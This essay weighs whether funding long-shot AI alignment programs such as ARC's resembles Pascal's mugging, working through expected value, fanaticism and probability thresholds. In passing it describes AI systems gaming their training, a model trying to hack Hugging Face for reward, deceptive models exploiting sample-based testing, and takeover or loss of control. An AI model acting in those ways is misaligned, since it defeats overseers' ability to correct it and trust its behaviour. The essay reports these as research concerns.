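# Long-Shot Alignment Research and Pascal's Mugging

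## Long shots, expected value and Pascal's mugging

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most of it improves methods that developers already use. A few programs aim at a complete solution, and the leaders of some give their own program about a one-in-ten chance of success, or less. Funders support such long shots (programs with roughly a 1 to 10 percent chance of reaching their main goal) because they think success would be worth an enormous amount. To some critics this looks like Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over money by promising a reward so large that even a negligible chance of it seems to justify paying.

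### Why some alignment research aims at a full solution

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes building systems aligned with human goals as a leading approach to safe AI, both in large AI companies and in academic work on AI safety. The main danger this approach addresses is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Misaligned systems make loss of control more likely, though experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Takeover risk is the probability that AI systems permanently escape human control.

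AI developers mostly work on alignment with the tools they have. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind plans to give human overseers better help in judging a model's outputs, train the model on those judgments, and then monitor and restrict the model in case the training has failed. DeepMind favours techniques that fit into current AI development, but adds that slower research bets, such as the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents, also deserve funding.

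The argument for the slower bets is that the mainstream methods could all fail together. Paul Christiano, who returned in August 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sorts most current work into three groups in *Returning to ARC* (2026): shaping what models learn from training, preventing harmful behaviour through monitoring and control, and detecting misalignment. If very capable models learn to game any training that developers design, all attempts to improve the training would fail at once. Detection would reveal the problem but not fix it. Christiano thinks that delaying AI development at that point would probably gain months or years, not decades, so he wants some people to work on a replacement now. ARC's candidate is a method for explaining why a neural network behaves as it does, precisely enough to predict what it will do in new situations. He presents it as a backup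 plan and gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals.

### Expected value

The standard argument for paying for a 10% chance is based on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If an action could lead to outcomes worth v₁, v₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …, and the better action is the one with the higher expected value.

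Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large philanthropic funder of alignment research, explains its policy in *Hits-Based Giving* with two hypothetical grants of $1 million each. The first is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The second would prevent 5,000 if it worked, but nine times out of ten it would achieve nothing. The second grant's expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, so the funder regards the two as equally promising.

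The second grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and otherwise prevents none, so 500 is the average over many such grants. If a funder made fifty independent grants like this, the chance that all of them would fail is only about 0.5%. This makes a 10% chance fairly easy to accept as one of a large set.

The same formula, though, applies at probabilities below 10%. A grant with a 5% chance of success would match the sure 500 if success prevented 10,000 deaths. At 1%, success would have to prevent 50,000, and at one in a million, 500 million. Fifty independent grants at one in a million would almost certainly all fail, so funding many of them no longer makes a success likely, but the expected value of each is still 500 deaths prevented.

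### Hits-based giving

The two imaginary grants go back to Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, where he was one of two people who had to approve every grant. He wrote that the organization would support even work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough, and he suspected that much of the best philanthropy does fail. On this view, giving is a "hits business" like venture capital, in which a few enormous successes produce most of the good and make up for the many failures.

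Karnofsky's evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that helped set off the Green Revolution, which by a common estimate saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was, on one historian's account, the sole funder of crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that there might be far more failures that have been forgotten, but answered that his examples came from a short list of very prominent philanthropists. This only partly answers the objection, since those philanthropists could also have made many gifts that failed. He also cited no odds that anyone wrote down beforehand. The cases are good evidence that unpromising gifts sometimes do enormous good, but weaker evidence that a funder can tell a 5% chance of success from a 0.05% one.

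According to Karnofsky, a hits-based funder does not require strong evidence, a high probability of success or expert agreement, and does not expect to be able to justify every grant in writing. It accepts controversy and some risk of living in an intellectual bubble. It looks for problems that are important, tractable and neglected by other funders. It relies on people with deep knowledge of a field, and it keeps the number of decision-makers small because a compromise among many people rarely produces an extraordinary bet. Since nobody can list every outcome with its probability, it uses the shortcut of estimating how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals, and how much damage it could do if it were misguided.

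Coefficient Giving's current page keeps most of this and adds some checks. The funder tries to support only grantees with clear goals and visible outputs, and turns down a project if it cannot tell what success would look like. Its staff forecast each grant's odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out. The successes it reports include its support from 2017 for David Baker's work on protein design, which helped Baker win a Nobel Prize in 2024. It also reports misses, such as its funding for gene drives against malaria, which has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic. It says that this, together with the real costs of failed bets, can be a practical reason to prefer a safer grant even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value.

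Neither version sets a lowest acceptable probability. Tractability and clear goals will screen out many hopeless projects. But if the best case is the survival of humanity, its value is so large that the shortcut can make the expected value look high at almost any odds.

### Pascal's mugging

In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation. The number 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is an exponent tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger.

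Yudkowsky accepted that the story is absurd and deserves a minute probability, but argued that this probability would not be small enough to offset the number of victims. He was thinking of Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the principle that simpler hypotheses are likelier. Under it, each additional bit in the shortest computer program for a hypothesis halves that hypothesis's starting probability. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 has a very short program, so a few more symbols in the threat multiply the victims enormously while lowering the probability only modestly. As symbols are added, the product of the two grows without limit.

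The same trick works with smaller numbers. Suppose five dollars would otherwise do 1 unit of good, and the stranger promises 10 million units in return. Someone who puts the chance of delivery at one in a million faces an expected gain of 10 units, compared with the 1 unit the money would otherwise do. If they lower their estimate to one in a billion, the stranger raises the promise to 10 billion units, and the expected gain is 10 again. The stranger can always do this unless the listener's credence (their degree of belief, expressed as a probability) falls at least as fast as the promise rises.

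Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the idea into a dialogue between a mugger who has forgotten his gun and the philosopher Blaise Pascal. The mugger first offers to bring back double the contents of the wallet the next day, then ten times the contents. Pascal refuses both offers and puts the chance that the man will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal reasonably replies that the man is much less likely to be willing or able to hand over 20,000 livres. The mugger then offers happy days instead of money, claiming magical powers to grant any finite number of them. Pascal concedes a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the powers are real and that the mugger will use them as promised. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, an expected gain of 100 days in exchange for one, and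 Pascal hands over the wallet.

In Bostrom's version of the mugging, Pascal accepts several assumptions before he loses the argument. He values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000, with no upper limit. He is not averse to risk and does not prefer benefits that come sooner. Once the discussion turns to magic, he also states a credence and holds it fixed while the mugger chooses the payoff. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than give a mugger five dollars, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory account of where the calculation goes wrong. He worried about an AI that did the calculation and simply acted on the result.

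### The wager and the mugging

The name "Pascal's mugging" alludes to Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that a person should wager on God's existence because the reward for a correct bet is infinite. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* compares this to a lottery with an infinite prize, where a ticket has infinite expected value as long as the chance of winning is above zero.

That feature is also the wager's weakness. Many possible gods could offer infinite rewards for incompatible beliefs, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and if all these bets have infinite expected value, the calculation cannot choose among them. Bostrom's Pascal reasonably suspects that infinity is the problem, but the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite. With finite payoffs, the calculation does give an answer. Rival possibilities would have to cancel exactly for Pascal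 to ignore the offer, and Yudkowsky argued that with numbers like 3↑↑↑↑3, the slightest imbalance between them would outweigh everything else.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers call the general principle behind the mugging "fanaticism". *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it by comparing a safe option, which gives a value v for certain, with a risky option, which gives a value V with probability ε and nothing otherwise. Fanaticism is the view that for any ε above zero and any finite v, some finite V is large enough to make the risky option better.

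Expected value reasoning implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, because for any sure value v and any nonzero probability ε, however small, a gamble with probability ε of a payoff greater than v/ε has the higher expected value. Wilkinson's opening example compares a $2,000 donation that is certain to save one life from malaria with speculative physics research that might, with a probability that could be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, allow infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. He defends choosing the research, though he finds this counterintuitive. One way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how much any outcome can count. If no outcome could count for more than a million units, a one-in-a-million gamble could never be worth more than 1 unit, so a sure 2 units would be better however large the promised payoff.

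Under this definition, a fanatic can still reject some long shots and refuse to pay any actual mugger, because the payoff offered may be too small for its probability. Taking a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths also doesn't commit a funder to any view about one-in-a-quadrillion chances.

### Which probability counts

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, defends work on AI risk on the obvious ground that 10% and 1% are ordinary probabilities, which people reason about all the time. About 1% of people have red hair. The forum's topic page on Pascal's mugging (2022) also warns that people misapply the term to anything with high stakes, whatever its probability. That seems right for a program with a 5% chance of success. In Bostrom's version, Pascal gave the mugger odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, and 5% is 500 trillion times as large.

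A commenter objects that the post defends the wrong probability. In some arguments for this work, the commenter says, the small probability is the chance that the future will contain the septillions of people whose lives make the stakes astronomical. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows that a mugging doesn't need magic by building one from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it.

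A funder's chance of making the difference is smaller than a program's chance of success, because a successful program changes the outcome only if things would otherwise have gone badly, and a single grant pays for only part of a program. As an example of what ARC's work might achieve over the next few years, Christiano gives a cut in takeover risk from 20% to 19.6%. Suppose that a program with that effect costs $100 million (a stipulated figure, not ARC's budget) and that each dollar buys an equal share of the reduction. A grant of $1 million then lowers takeover risk by 0.004 percentage points, a 1 in 25,000 chance of making the difference. That chance is 1,250 times smaller than 5%, but 400 billion times larger than the one Pascal gave the mugger. The dispute is over whether a funder who accepts such odds because the stakes are vast is reasoning as in the example of the 5,000 deaths, or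 as Pascal did when he gave up his wallet.

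## What alignment researchers say their odds are

Published odds for ambitious alignment programs are scarce, and they are hard to compare because researchers define success differently and use different deadlines. Paul Christiano's are the most detailed. In August 2026 he gave ARC a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before the arrival of broadly superhuman AI, which would make its researchers' work obsolete. Faster AI progress would therefore leave ARC less time.

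### ARC's two bets

Once ARC can predict a network's behaviour from an explanation of how the network works, it plans to train the network against those predictions. Christiano thinks the plan depends mainly on two bets.

One bet is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Someone who simulates balls bouncing around a pool table might be surprised to find that the balls favour one side. Christiano argues that in essentially every case like this, people have eventually understood the result well enough to derive it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". Neural networks look like an exception. A researcher can measure a language model's score on random maths problems, but nobody can work out that score in advance by analysing the network. Christiano thinks networks differ from other computations only in being more complex, and he considers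 this bet very likely to prove right.

The other bet is that finding the explanations is feasible. Mathematicians discovered and explained their surprising phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the automatic procedure that trains a network by adjusting its numerical weights in small steps, produces behaviours far too complex to find or explain that way. ARC hopes that a similar automatic search could find the explanations, which would require that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Christiano takes some encouragement from the history of mathematics, but he puts the chance that this bet is right at less than 50%.

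"Less than 50-50" could mean 45% or 15%, so the overall figure of 10% can't be calculated from the two bets. ARC's goals are also demanding. It would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently, make the method work for models trained on real-world data, and produce estimates good enough to answer questions that ordinary testing can't.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's personal account of the agenda, gives no odds but describes how much is missing. Ordinary testing runs a model on a sample of inputs and relies on it behaving similarly on the rest, which a deceptive model could exploit. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic even if it never does so in a test. It already has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does. But that advantage is an average over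 networks with random weights, and trained networks have structure that random ones lack. ARC would have to identify that structure and use it in the estimate, and the researcher concedes that the team does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. ARC has also spent very little time on real-world data or on deciding what behaviour the finished method should reward. So the 10% is a forecast about a method with one component that works in simple cases and several others that ARC has barely started.

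Christiano thinks that if ARC's program fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, because it is pursuing a specific technical claim that could turn out false. A funder who could stop paying then would lose much less than the program's full cost.

### How likely the mainstream methods are to fail

A backup's value also depends on how likely the main plan is to fail. Christiano guesses there is a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. This is close to his overall probability of an AI takeover, but he says the match is partly a coincidence. Developers could apply sound methods badly and fail to prevent a takeover, or researchers could find a replacement in time if existing methods break down.

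John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents and abstraction, is much more pessimistic about mainstream alignment work. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) he recalls giving roughly a 10% chance to "alignment by default", in which developers reward good behaviour, fix problems as they notice them, and end up with an AI that wants what people want. His main objection is that human raters make systematic errors, so a model that learns perfectly from their ratings learns to produce whatever they wrongly approve of. Christiano's estimate covers monitoring and control as well as training, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, Christiano thinks the usual approach will probably work, and Wentworth thinks it will probably fail. Even if they agreed on a backup's chance of success, they could disagree severalfold about how much good it would do.

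### Wentworth's "better than 50/50"

Wentworth is also far more confident in his own approach than Christiano is in ARC's. In *The Plan* (2021), he gave it a "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time", meaning before artificial general intelligence (AGI) kills everyone. His median estimate for AGI was 10 to 15 years. He planned to resolve researchers' basic confusions about what agents and goals are, and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them.

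*The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) explains how he arrived at the figure. Judging by how fast the work seemed to be going, he privately expected the plan to take about eight years, with three for the core theory and five for making it work in practice. He published more cautious odds to allow for unpleasant surprises and for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. A year later, he thought he was on the eight-year schedule or slightly ahead of it, and he was a little more optimistic.

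His more specific forecasts have gone less well. He had hoped that by mid-2022 he would have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments. (A natural abstraction is a concept, such as the temperature of a gas, that many different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured.) He reported that this "basically didn't happen", although the theory had moved faster than he expected. He also gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. In Christiano's survey of the field in 2026, the large majority of alignment research is on other topics. One missed forecast at 40% is weak evidence about anyone's judgment, but Wentworth's optimism relied on this kind of convergence.

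In the 2023 version, Wentworth also changed his approach: he now wanted to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts, choose a good goal from among them, and point the AI at that goal. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) keeps this approach and neither repeats nor withdraws the odds from 2021. It describes one mathematical result as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and the search for the next one as "wide open, very exploratory". One reader replied that progress looked slow for someone who had claimed to be so close, but said they had not followed the research in detail since mid-2024.

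In 2021 Wentworth predicted that within about five years he would have a workable framework with a general roadmap and tools, whether or not other researchers adopted it. That period ends around the end of 2026, and an open-ended search for the next foothold doesn't sound like a general roadmap. His "better than 50/50" is best treated as a five-year-old estimate for an earlier version of the plan.

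### Researchers who give no number

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, gives no percentage. In 2022 she described her plan's chance of success as unimpressive but not negligible. She worried that time would run out, and that developers might botch the implementation even if the theory were ready. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that her research would lead to a solution. But because most of the work was still ahead, she found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time, which is what a funder needs to know.

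Ambitious mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer neural networks so thoroughly that developers could safely use the findings in training. Christiano considers it quite similar to ARC's agenda, but thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to work. If he is judging both by the same standard of success, his view implies odds well below 10% for ambitious interpretability. However, he is judging a rival approach and gives no number for it. Wentworth's revised plan also depends on interpretability, but he gave his odds before revising it.

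The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, is known for its pessimism. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would gladly accept a powerful AGI that carried out some crucial task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thought that with the techniques available then, the world was on course for near-certain extinction. This implies near-zero odds of success, but he gives no percentage, and he is judging the whole field rather than a MIRI program that someone could fund. On his view, the risk is far higher than Christiano's figures imply, and a program is much less likely to avert it.

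### When the goal moves

A program's original plan for success can also stop being workable while its research goes well. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million program at ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It first aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its designers hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

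In November 2025 ARIA decided not to select a team to develop specialised AI for the program. David Dalrymple, who was then running it, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the capabilities the team was meant to create, and that he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into a broader toolkit for mathematical verification. The announcement gives no probability of success for either plan.

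Nora Ammann took over the program in 2026 (ARIA, 2026). She wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised program thesis of May 2026, that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. So the program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid AI progress had also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might stay out of open circulation. ARIA cancelled a planned call for applications in physical infrastructure and is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure.

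AI developed outside ARIA's program progressed faster than expected, and the political outcome that the demonstration was supposed to encourage became less likely. ARIA does not report that the mathematics failed. The verification tools may still prove very useful, but that would be a different success from the one the program first set out to achieve. An estimate of the chance of technical success alone would not account for this kind of change.

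### A smaller risk to avert

In January 2026, Dalrymple also cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In July he put his probability of doom at 5% in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026).

In the online dialogue *Is there a natural abstraction of good*, he attributes this to something like a phase transition in language models between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks they came to grasp what it means to be good instead of merely mirroring human values. He still believes that an AI can, in principle, have strategic abilities without moral ones.

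Dalrymple's January estimate was a 5 to 8 percent chance of extinction if alignment made no further progress. On that estimate, all future alignment research combined could reduce the risk by at most 5 to 8 percentage points. The maximum reduction under his earlier estimate was roughly seven times as large. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, went further. He told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work when he thought current strategies would be enough.

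Other researchers in the same article think that the hard part hasn't started. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than humans, which nobody has yet had to do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to start failing once models reach that level. He also thinks that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could lower the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, so how much risk remains for long-shot research to avert depends partly on what everyone else does.

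Christiano reads the recent evidence differently from Dalrymple. He thinks the last few years have made it look more likely that penalising bad behaviour produces models that simply try harder to avoid the penalty. He also thinks a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to earn reward differs only in scale from one that would try to take over the US government.

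Dalrymple is optimistic because AI systems seem to understand morality, but these systems are still below the level at which Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt expect the worst problems. This optimism is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone will need a backup, and little reason to abandon one. Still, the 20% in Christiano's example is one informed person's estimate, and Dalrymple, who is also informed, arrived at 5% for a related risk after years on the same problem.

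### From 1 in 10 to 1 in 25,000

The figure of 1 in 25,000 for the $1 million grant's chance of making the difference starts from Christiano's estimate of 1 in 10. If takeover risk is 20%, humans stay in control in 80% of cases whether or not ARC succeeds. In some of the remaining cases, developers might ignore ARC's method or apply it badly, or someone else might have found it in time without ARC's current work.

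Christiano doesn't put a number on each of these steps. His cut from 20% to 19.6% is a net estimate, which also includes some smaller ways in which ARC's work could help. He calls it "a couple percent", meaning a couple of percent of the existing risk. In absolute terms it is

20% − 19.6% = 0.4 percentage points = 0.004 = 1 in 250.

One way to get from 1 in 10 to 1 in 250 is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.004.

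Here 0.10 is the chance that the research succeeds and 0.20 is the chance that AI would otherwise take over. The 0.50 is the chance that a successful method would prevent the takeover, and the 0.40 is the chance that nobody would have had the method in time without ARC's present work. The last two numbers are invented for illustration, and multiplying all four assumes that ARC is equally likely to succeed whether or not a takeover is coming. The result, 0.4 percentage points, is a net reduction in the chance of a takeover, so treating it as the program's probability of making a difference also assumes that the research can't backfire.

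The remaining step uses the stipulated $100 million budget and equal returns on every dollar, which make a $1 million grant responsible for a hundredth of the effect:

1/250 × 1/100 = 1/25,000, or 0.004 percentage points.

The grant's chance of making the difference is inversely proportional to the budget. It would be 1 in 12,500 if the same reduction cost $50 million, and 1 in 50,000 if it cost $200 million.

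Equal returns on every dollar are harder to believe, because a program usually funds its best people and most promising ideas first. Suppose instead that the reduction in risk grows with the square root of spending, so that doubling the effect takes four times the money, and that the full $100 million still lowers it by 0.4 points. The first $1 million then achieves √(1/100), or a tenth, of the whole effect, and the last $1 million achieves 1 − √(99/100), or about half a percent. If the reduction grows with the fourth root of spending, the last $1 million achieves only about a quarter of a percent.

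| How returns behave | Which $1 million | Cut in takeover risk (percentage points) | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any | 0.004 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Square root | First | 0.04 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Square root | Last | about 0.002 | about 1 in 50,000 |
| Fourth root | Last | about 0.001 | about 1 in 100,000 |

A funder who contributes when the program is nearly fully funded should therefore expect less than the linear figure, while the first funder may get ten times as much.

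The answer also depends on the starting risk. If takeover risk were 5% and the program still removed a fiftieth of it, the program would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. A $1 million grant would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference with linear returns. With square-root returns, the last million would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance.

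## What separates a long shot from a mugging

A 1 in 25,000 chance of making the difference is tiny for a charitable gift, but it is far higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging. Philosophers and bloggers have proposed several ways to tell a long shot from a mugging, and each fails in some case. The example grant of $1 million to a program like ARC's passes some of these tests more easily than others.

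### The probability of making a difference

People often answer the comparison with Pascal's mugging by pointing out that the risk of an AI catastrophe is high. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this answer is invalid. ("P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability of such a catastrophe.)

In his story, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for the listener's wallet. The listener thinks there is a 1 in a bajillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, and the stranger points out that the fate of 10 bajillion people depends on the coin. When the listener says this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be one, because the probability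 of hell is 50%. This reply shouldn't persuade anyone, because paying helps only if the stranger is telling the truth and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, so the 50% risk halves an already tiny probability.

Takeover risk is likewise one of the four factors that multiply to the program's 1 in 250 in the worked grant. If a takeover were certain without the program and the other factors stayed the same, the grant's chance of making the difference would rise only fivefold, to 1 in 5,000. If the research had a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the grant would be hopeless even if a takeover were certain.

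Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough that AI safety work isn't a mugging, partly because his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, since a great many people are just as closely connected and few of them have any effect on what presidents do.

One reader replied that people usually cite the high risk when discussing what a society or government should do. Thornley agreed that the argument works there. The argument assumes that a high risk comes with a good chance of averting it. He finds this assumption uncontroversial for a government but far too doubtful to leave unstated for an individual. Another reader called the argument a straw man, because the sceptics he knew already objected to the low chance of influencing the outcome. A third noted that safety work might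 cause a catastrophe, and Thornley agreed that this chance should count too.

An early defence of AI safety work tried to estimate one person's chance of making the difference. It assumed a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century and a 30% chance that more and earlier work could solve the safety problem. A team of five, working for their whole careers, would add a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. The team's chance of making the difference was then 0.10 × 0.003 = 0.03%, and each member's share was 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000. The estimate also assumed that five people would increase the field's total effort by 20%. The field is much larger now, so a newcomer's share would probably be smaller.

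Thornley is right that the probability to examine is the chance that the grant makes the difference. In the worked example that is 1 in 25,000, not the 20% takeover risk or the 10% chance of success. But that doesn't settle how small the chance must be for something to count as a Pascal's mugging. Someone in the discussion asked whether voting is one, and a single vote is far less likely to make the difference than the grant is.

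### A line at one in a million

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis (2022) proposes one in a million as a conservative threshold. He argues that chances at or above it shouldn't prompt worries about Pascal's mugging, because people routinely guard against risks that small and consider it prudent.

Lewis's main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. A pilot who skipped the planning would almost certainly land safely, but nobody thinks the pilots who do it are being tricked. Lewis also cites astronomers' search for asteroids large enough to destroy civilisation, which hit Earth with a probability of about 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century. In an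 election with n voters, he puts the chance of casting the deciding vote at between 1/n and 10/n, so with more than 10 million voters it is below one in a million. The asteroid and voting figures are at or below his threshold, which suggests that the threshold is indeed conservative.

The worked grant's chance is 40 in a million. Even under the least favourable assumptions tried so far, with a 5% takeover risk and square-root returns, the last $1 million has a chance of about 5 in a million. Another blog post, *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, argues that nobody should dismiss a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as Pascalian. The worked grant falls below that threshold, but a $2.5 million grant to the same program would reach it.

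With any line of this kind, the verdict depends on how the action is divided up. If returns are linear, $25,000 given to the program buys a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, and $1,000 buys 1 in 25 million. It would be strange to call the larger donor prudent and the smaller donor the victim of a mugging. Lewis illustrates the problem with crossing the road. He estimates that failing to look both ways carries a risk of injury of about 8 in a million per crossing, which looks negligible. But someone who crossed without looking once a day for fifty years would have roughly a one in seven chance of being hurt. Lewis therefore suggests a looser rule, under which a chance is acceptable if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the action.

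A commenter on Lewis's post uses the same observation against him. The lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1%, and habitually wearing a seatbelt reduces it noticeably, so everyday precautions may really involve chances of 1 in 1,000 or more. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would allow the whole program, at 1 in 250, but exclude the worked grant. The commenter also thinks the size of the sacrifice matters. Giving one's life to a religion that has a 1% chance of being true still feels Pascalian to him, and so does devoting a career to a small chance of preventing extinction. This seems reasonable as a description of why people feel mugged, but it counts less against the worked grant, because spending $1 million leaves a large funder plenty for safer projects.

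### Whether anything supports the number

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell likes Lewis's line but thinks that much smaller chances can be respectable too. In a comment on the same post, he imagines ever larger elections. As the electorate grows, the chance of casting the deciding vote falls roughly in proportion, but the number of people affected rises, so the case for voting stays about as strong. He would also accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction through a new asteroid-tracking program, if good astronomical models supported the figure. Chappell considers a tiny probability Pascalian only when it lacks this kind of support, because then someone has more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* contains a similar rule of thumb, that something has probably gone wrong if an argument's conclusion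 is both speculative and fanatical.

Chappell's criterion explains why voters and astronomers don't look like victims, but it does less well with a gamble whose odds everybody knows. Suppose a fair machine draws one ticket out of 10 quadrillion and gives the winner 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Bostrom's Pascal gave up his wallet for the same odds and prize, but here nobody has made anything up. The criterion gives no reason to refuse this gamble, yet many people would. Requiring good evidence for a probability protects people against con artists, but it doesn't solve the puzzle of fanaticism.

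The odds given for alignment research aren't backed by a model like those used for elections or asteroids. Christiano's 10% is the judgment of someone who knows the work well, and two of the four factors used to get from 10% to 1 in 250 are invented. The grant in the worked example can therefore meet Chappell's standard only by having odds that aren't ridiculously tiny, which depends on the estimate being roughly right.

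An estimate of a long shot's chance of success may be far off. One commenter says that any estimate of his own chance of preventing a catastrophe would multiply about five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the product is a factor of about 10^√5, or 170. If the estimate for the grant in the worked example were too high by that factor, the grant's actual chance would be about 1 in 4 million.

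Expected value depends on the average over all these possibilities, though, and the average is harder to lower. Suppose a funder thinks the true chance is either 1 in 25,000 or zero. The funder would have to be more than 97.5% sure it was zero before the average fell below one in a million. Lewis prefers to handle weak evidence by cutting the estimate, by several orders of magnitude if necessary, and then taking the reduced figure at face value.

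Another commenter thinks Pascal's mugging is mainly about helplessness. A listener can't check the mugger's story until it is too late, and a layperson is in much the same position with AI safety researchers, whose mathematics is hard to follow and whose success would mean that a disaster never happened. A partial answer for ARC is that its program makes a technical claim that researchers can test, perhaps within a year. Pascal has no comparable way to test the mugger's powers before he hands over his wallet.

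### Contributions that add up

A reader of Thornley's post changes the coin story so that a bajillion payments are available, which together guarantee that everyone goes to heaven. Each payment has only a 1 in a bajillion chance of making the difference. If people refused every payment because of those odds, they would all risk hell to save their wallets, which is plainly a mistake. The reader thinks work on AI risk is similar, because ten thousand altruists would each want to live in a world where all of them contribute, even if no single person's work is likely to matter.

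Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes a project's chance of success from the effect of each dollar spent on it. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each added dollar adds very little to the probability of success, and he sees nothing Pascalian in that. He would object if the whole effort had a tiny chance and its supporters used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of alternatives. He also rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by huge impacts to justify work on existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). He argues that so many dangerous technologies are on the way that anyone who finds only a tiny chance of helping should be able to find a larger one elsewhere.

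On Yudkowsky's test, a funder should look at ARC's program as a whole, and a 10% chance of success is clearly large enough. Its 1 in 250 chance of making the difference is smaller but still ordinary. The comparison with a vote or a safety rule is imperfect, though, because all the votes in an election certainly decide it, and a safety rule has millions of flights on which it could save lives. ARC's program gets only one opportunity, and even if funders pay for all of it, there is a 99.6% chance that it makes no difference to whether AI takes over. The total effect would become large only if other programs contributed too. Ten programs with separate effects of this size would lower takeover risk by 4 percentage points.

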